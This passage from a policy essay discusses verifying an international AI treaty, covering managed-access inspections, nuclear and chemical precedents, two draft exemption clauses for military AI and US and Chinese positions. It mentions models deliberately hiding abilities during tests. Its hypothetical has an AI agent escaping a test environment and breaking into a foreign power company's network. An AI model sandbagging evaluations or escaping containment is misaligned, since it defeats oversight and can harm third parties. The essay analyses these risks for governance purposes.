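Managed access works less well for models than for chemicals. Covering a computer near a chemical sample doesn't affect a test for nerve agents. But a model can hide an ability, and testers detect this by reading its private reasoning and using versions without safeguards, both of which an inspected government would want to withhold. The government could still offer a compromise, such as letting an inspector's software search the reasoning for signs of deliberate failure and report only what it finds. Until such software is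 reliable, a finding under managed access that a model lacks an ability deserves less trust than a finding that it has one.

National law can also deny a right that a treaty grants. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a short-notice inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty allows no refusal.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let nuclear inspectors see its uranium centrifuges, saying that it wanted to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on an arrangement that let inspectors account for the uranium while Brazil kept much of the machinery covered. This was easier because the inspectors needed to check the uranium, not the machines. A similar arrangement would be harder for AI, because the model that inspectors need to examine is often the same thing that needs to be kept secret.

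A third party that both sides trust could run the tests, but most current candidates are trusted by only one side. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the June order. These centres depend on the Pentagon rather than AI companies for money, so they would be more independent than an auditor a company hires but would do little to reassure China.

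CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could be useful to a treaty if their reports followed a common format. For now, they answer to the companies that pay them, and the announced plans give other governments no role in the audits.

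The agency that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991 to monitor each other's nuclear material may be a better model for rivals. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, so neither has to believe that the inspectors are neutral. However, the two countries had already begun to reconcile, and neither had nuclear weapons to hide.

### Two draft clauses and one case

Nuclear safeguards also include a precedent for an exemption that other parties can see. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity. The agency doesn't receive classified information about the submarine or have the power to approve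 it.

Drafters of an AI treaty could choose between a clause that excludes military systems completely and one modelled on that arrangement.

> **Blanket exemption.** This Agreement does not apply to AI systems related to a Party's national defence or national security.

> **Exemption with notification.** A Party may withhold an AI system from testing by other Parties for reasons of national defence or security. It shall notify them within 30 days, naming the capability and stating whether the system exceeds the threshold. It shall protect the system against theft and prevent its escape during tests. It shall renew the notice each year. This exemption does not apply to any version offered to the public.

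Suppose a developer in State A finishes training a model in March. The model completes a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 runs, above the treaty's threshold of 5. State A's intelligence agency immediately signs a contract to use the model. During a test in May, an agent running on the model escapes the test environment and enters the network of a power company in State B. In July, the developer starts selling a version of the model to the public.

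| Month | Blanket exemption | Exemption with notification |
|---|---|---|
| March | State A tells nobody | State A has 30 days to notify the others that it is withholding a cyber model over the threshold |
| May | No treaty duty to contain the agent, and State B knows nothing about the model | The escape breaches a duty, and State B already knows that the model exists |
| July | State A can argue that the public version is still "related to" security | Inspectors test the public version |

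The two clauses differ most in their effects in May. Under the blanket clause, State B discovers an intrusion from a computer used by a foreign intelligence agency. State A may truthfully say that it was an accident, but it has to reveal the model's existence in the same message, and State B has good reason to suspect that State A invented the excuse. Under the other clause, State A can refer to a notice it sent before the model escaped. The containment duty might also have prevented the escape.

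If State A gives notice, its rival learns that State A has a strong cyber model and may speed up its own work in response. A series of notices would also show how often State A's agencies get new models. State A could reveal less by reporting the number of withheld systems twice a year instead of announcing each one, but then the notice might arrive after an accident.

State A could also fail to notify, and State B would have little chance of finding out. But that would violate the treaty, and State A would face consequences if a whistleblower exposed it. Under the blanket clause, hiding the model is legal, so State A would face no consequences under the treaty even if exposed. A government might abuse the notification clause more openly by withholding every important model, but its notices would give the other parties the evidence they need to complain or leave.

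The clause also depends on governments knowing which models their companies have. Under the American order, developers submit models voluntarily. If a developer chose not to submit one, the United States could unknowingly fail to send a notice that the treaty required. To prevent this, it would first need a domestic law requiring developers to report models over the threshold.

### The American and Chinese positions

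President Trump rejected international rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his term for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He argued that Americans had invented the technology, that it was producing extraordinary prosperity, and that rules could destroy its potential. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some "bad elements" that people had to manage carefully.

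China says it supports cooperation. According to the official summary of the Shenzhen meeting, as relayed by Global Times, Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In July he had told a Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran reports that he warned of "new historical injustices" if countries had unequal access to the technology, and encouraged them to use open-source models.

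These statements are little more than slogans, and neither leader said how he would treat military systems or foreign inspectors. They do suggest that the two countries would object to the same threshold for different reasons, the United States if it let an outside body delay an American model, and China if it let the United States keep the best models from everyone else. The June order, which excluded all foreigners, is close to what Xi was warning about. In November, China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed new American limits on remote access to advanced chips.

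The United States and China would object less to a duty to notify than to a duty to obtain a licence, because each government would still decide what its companies may build and sell. Trump might still call it globalist regulation, but his government has already agreed to tell China about AI incidents. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, so military AI is not entirely excluded from talks. Notices about models used by the Chinese army would test how far China's emphasis on openness extends.
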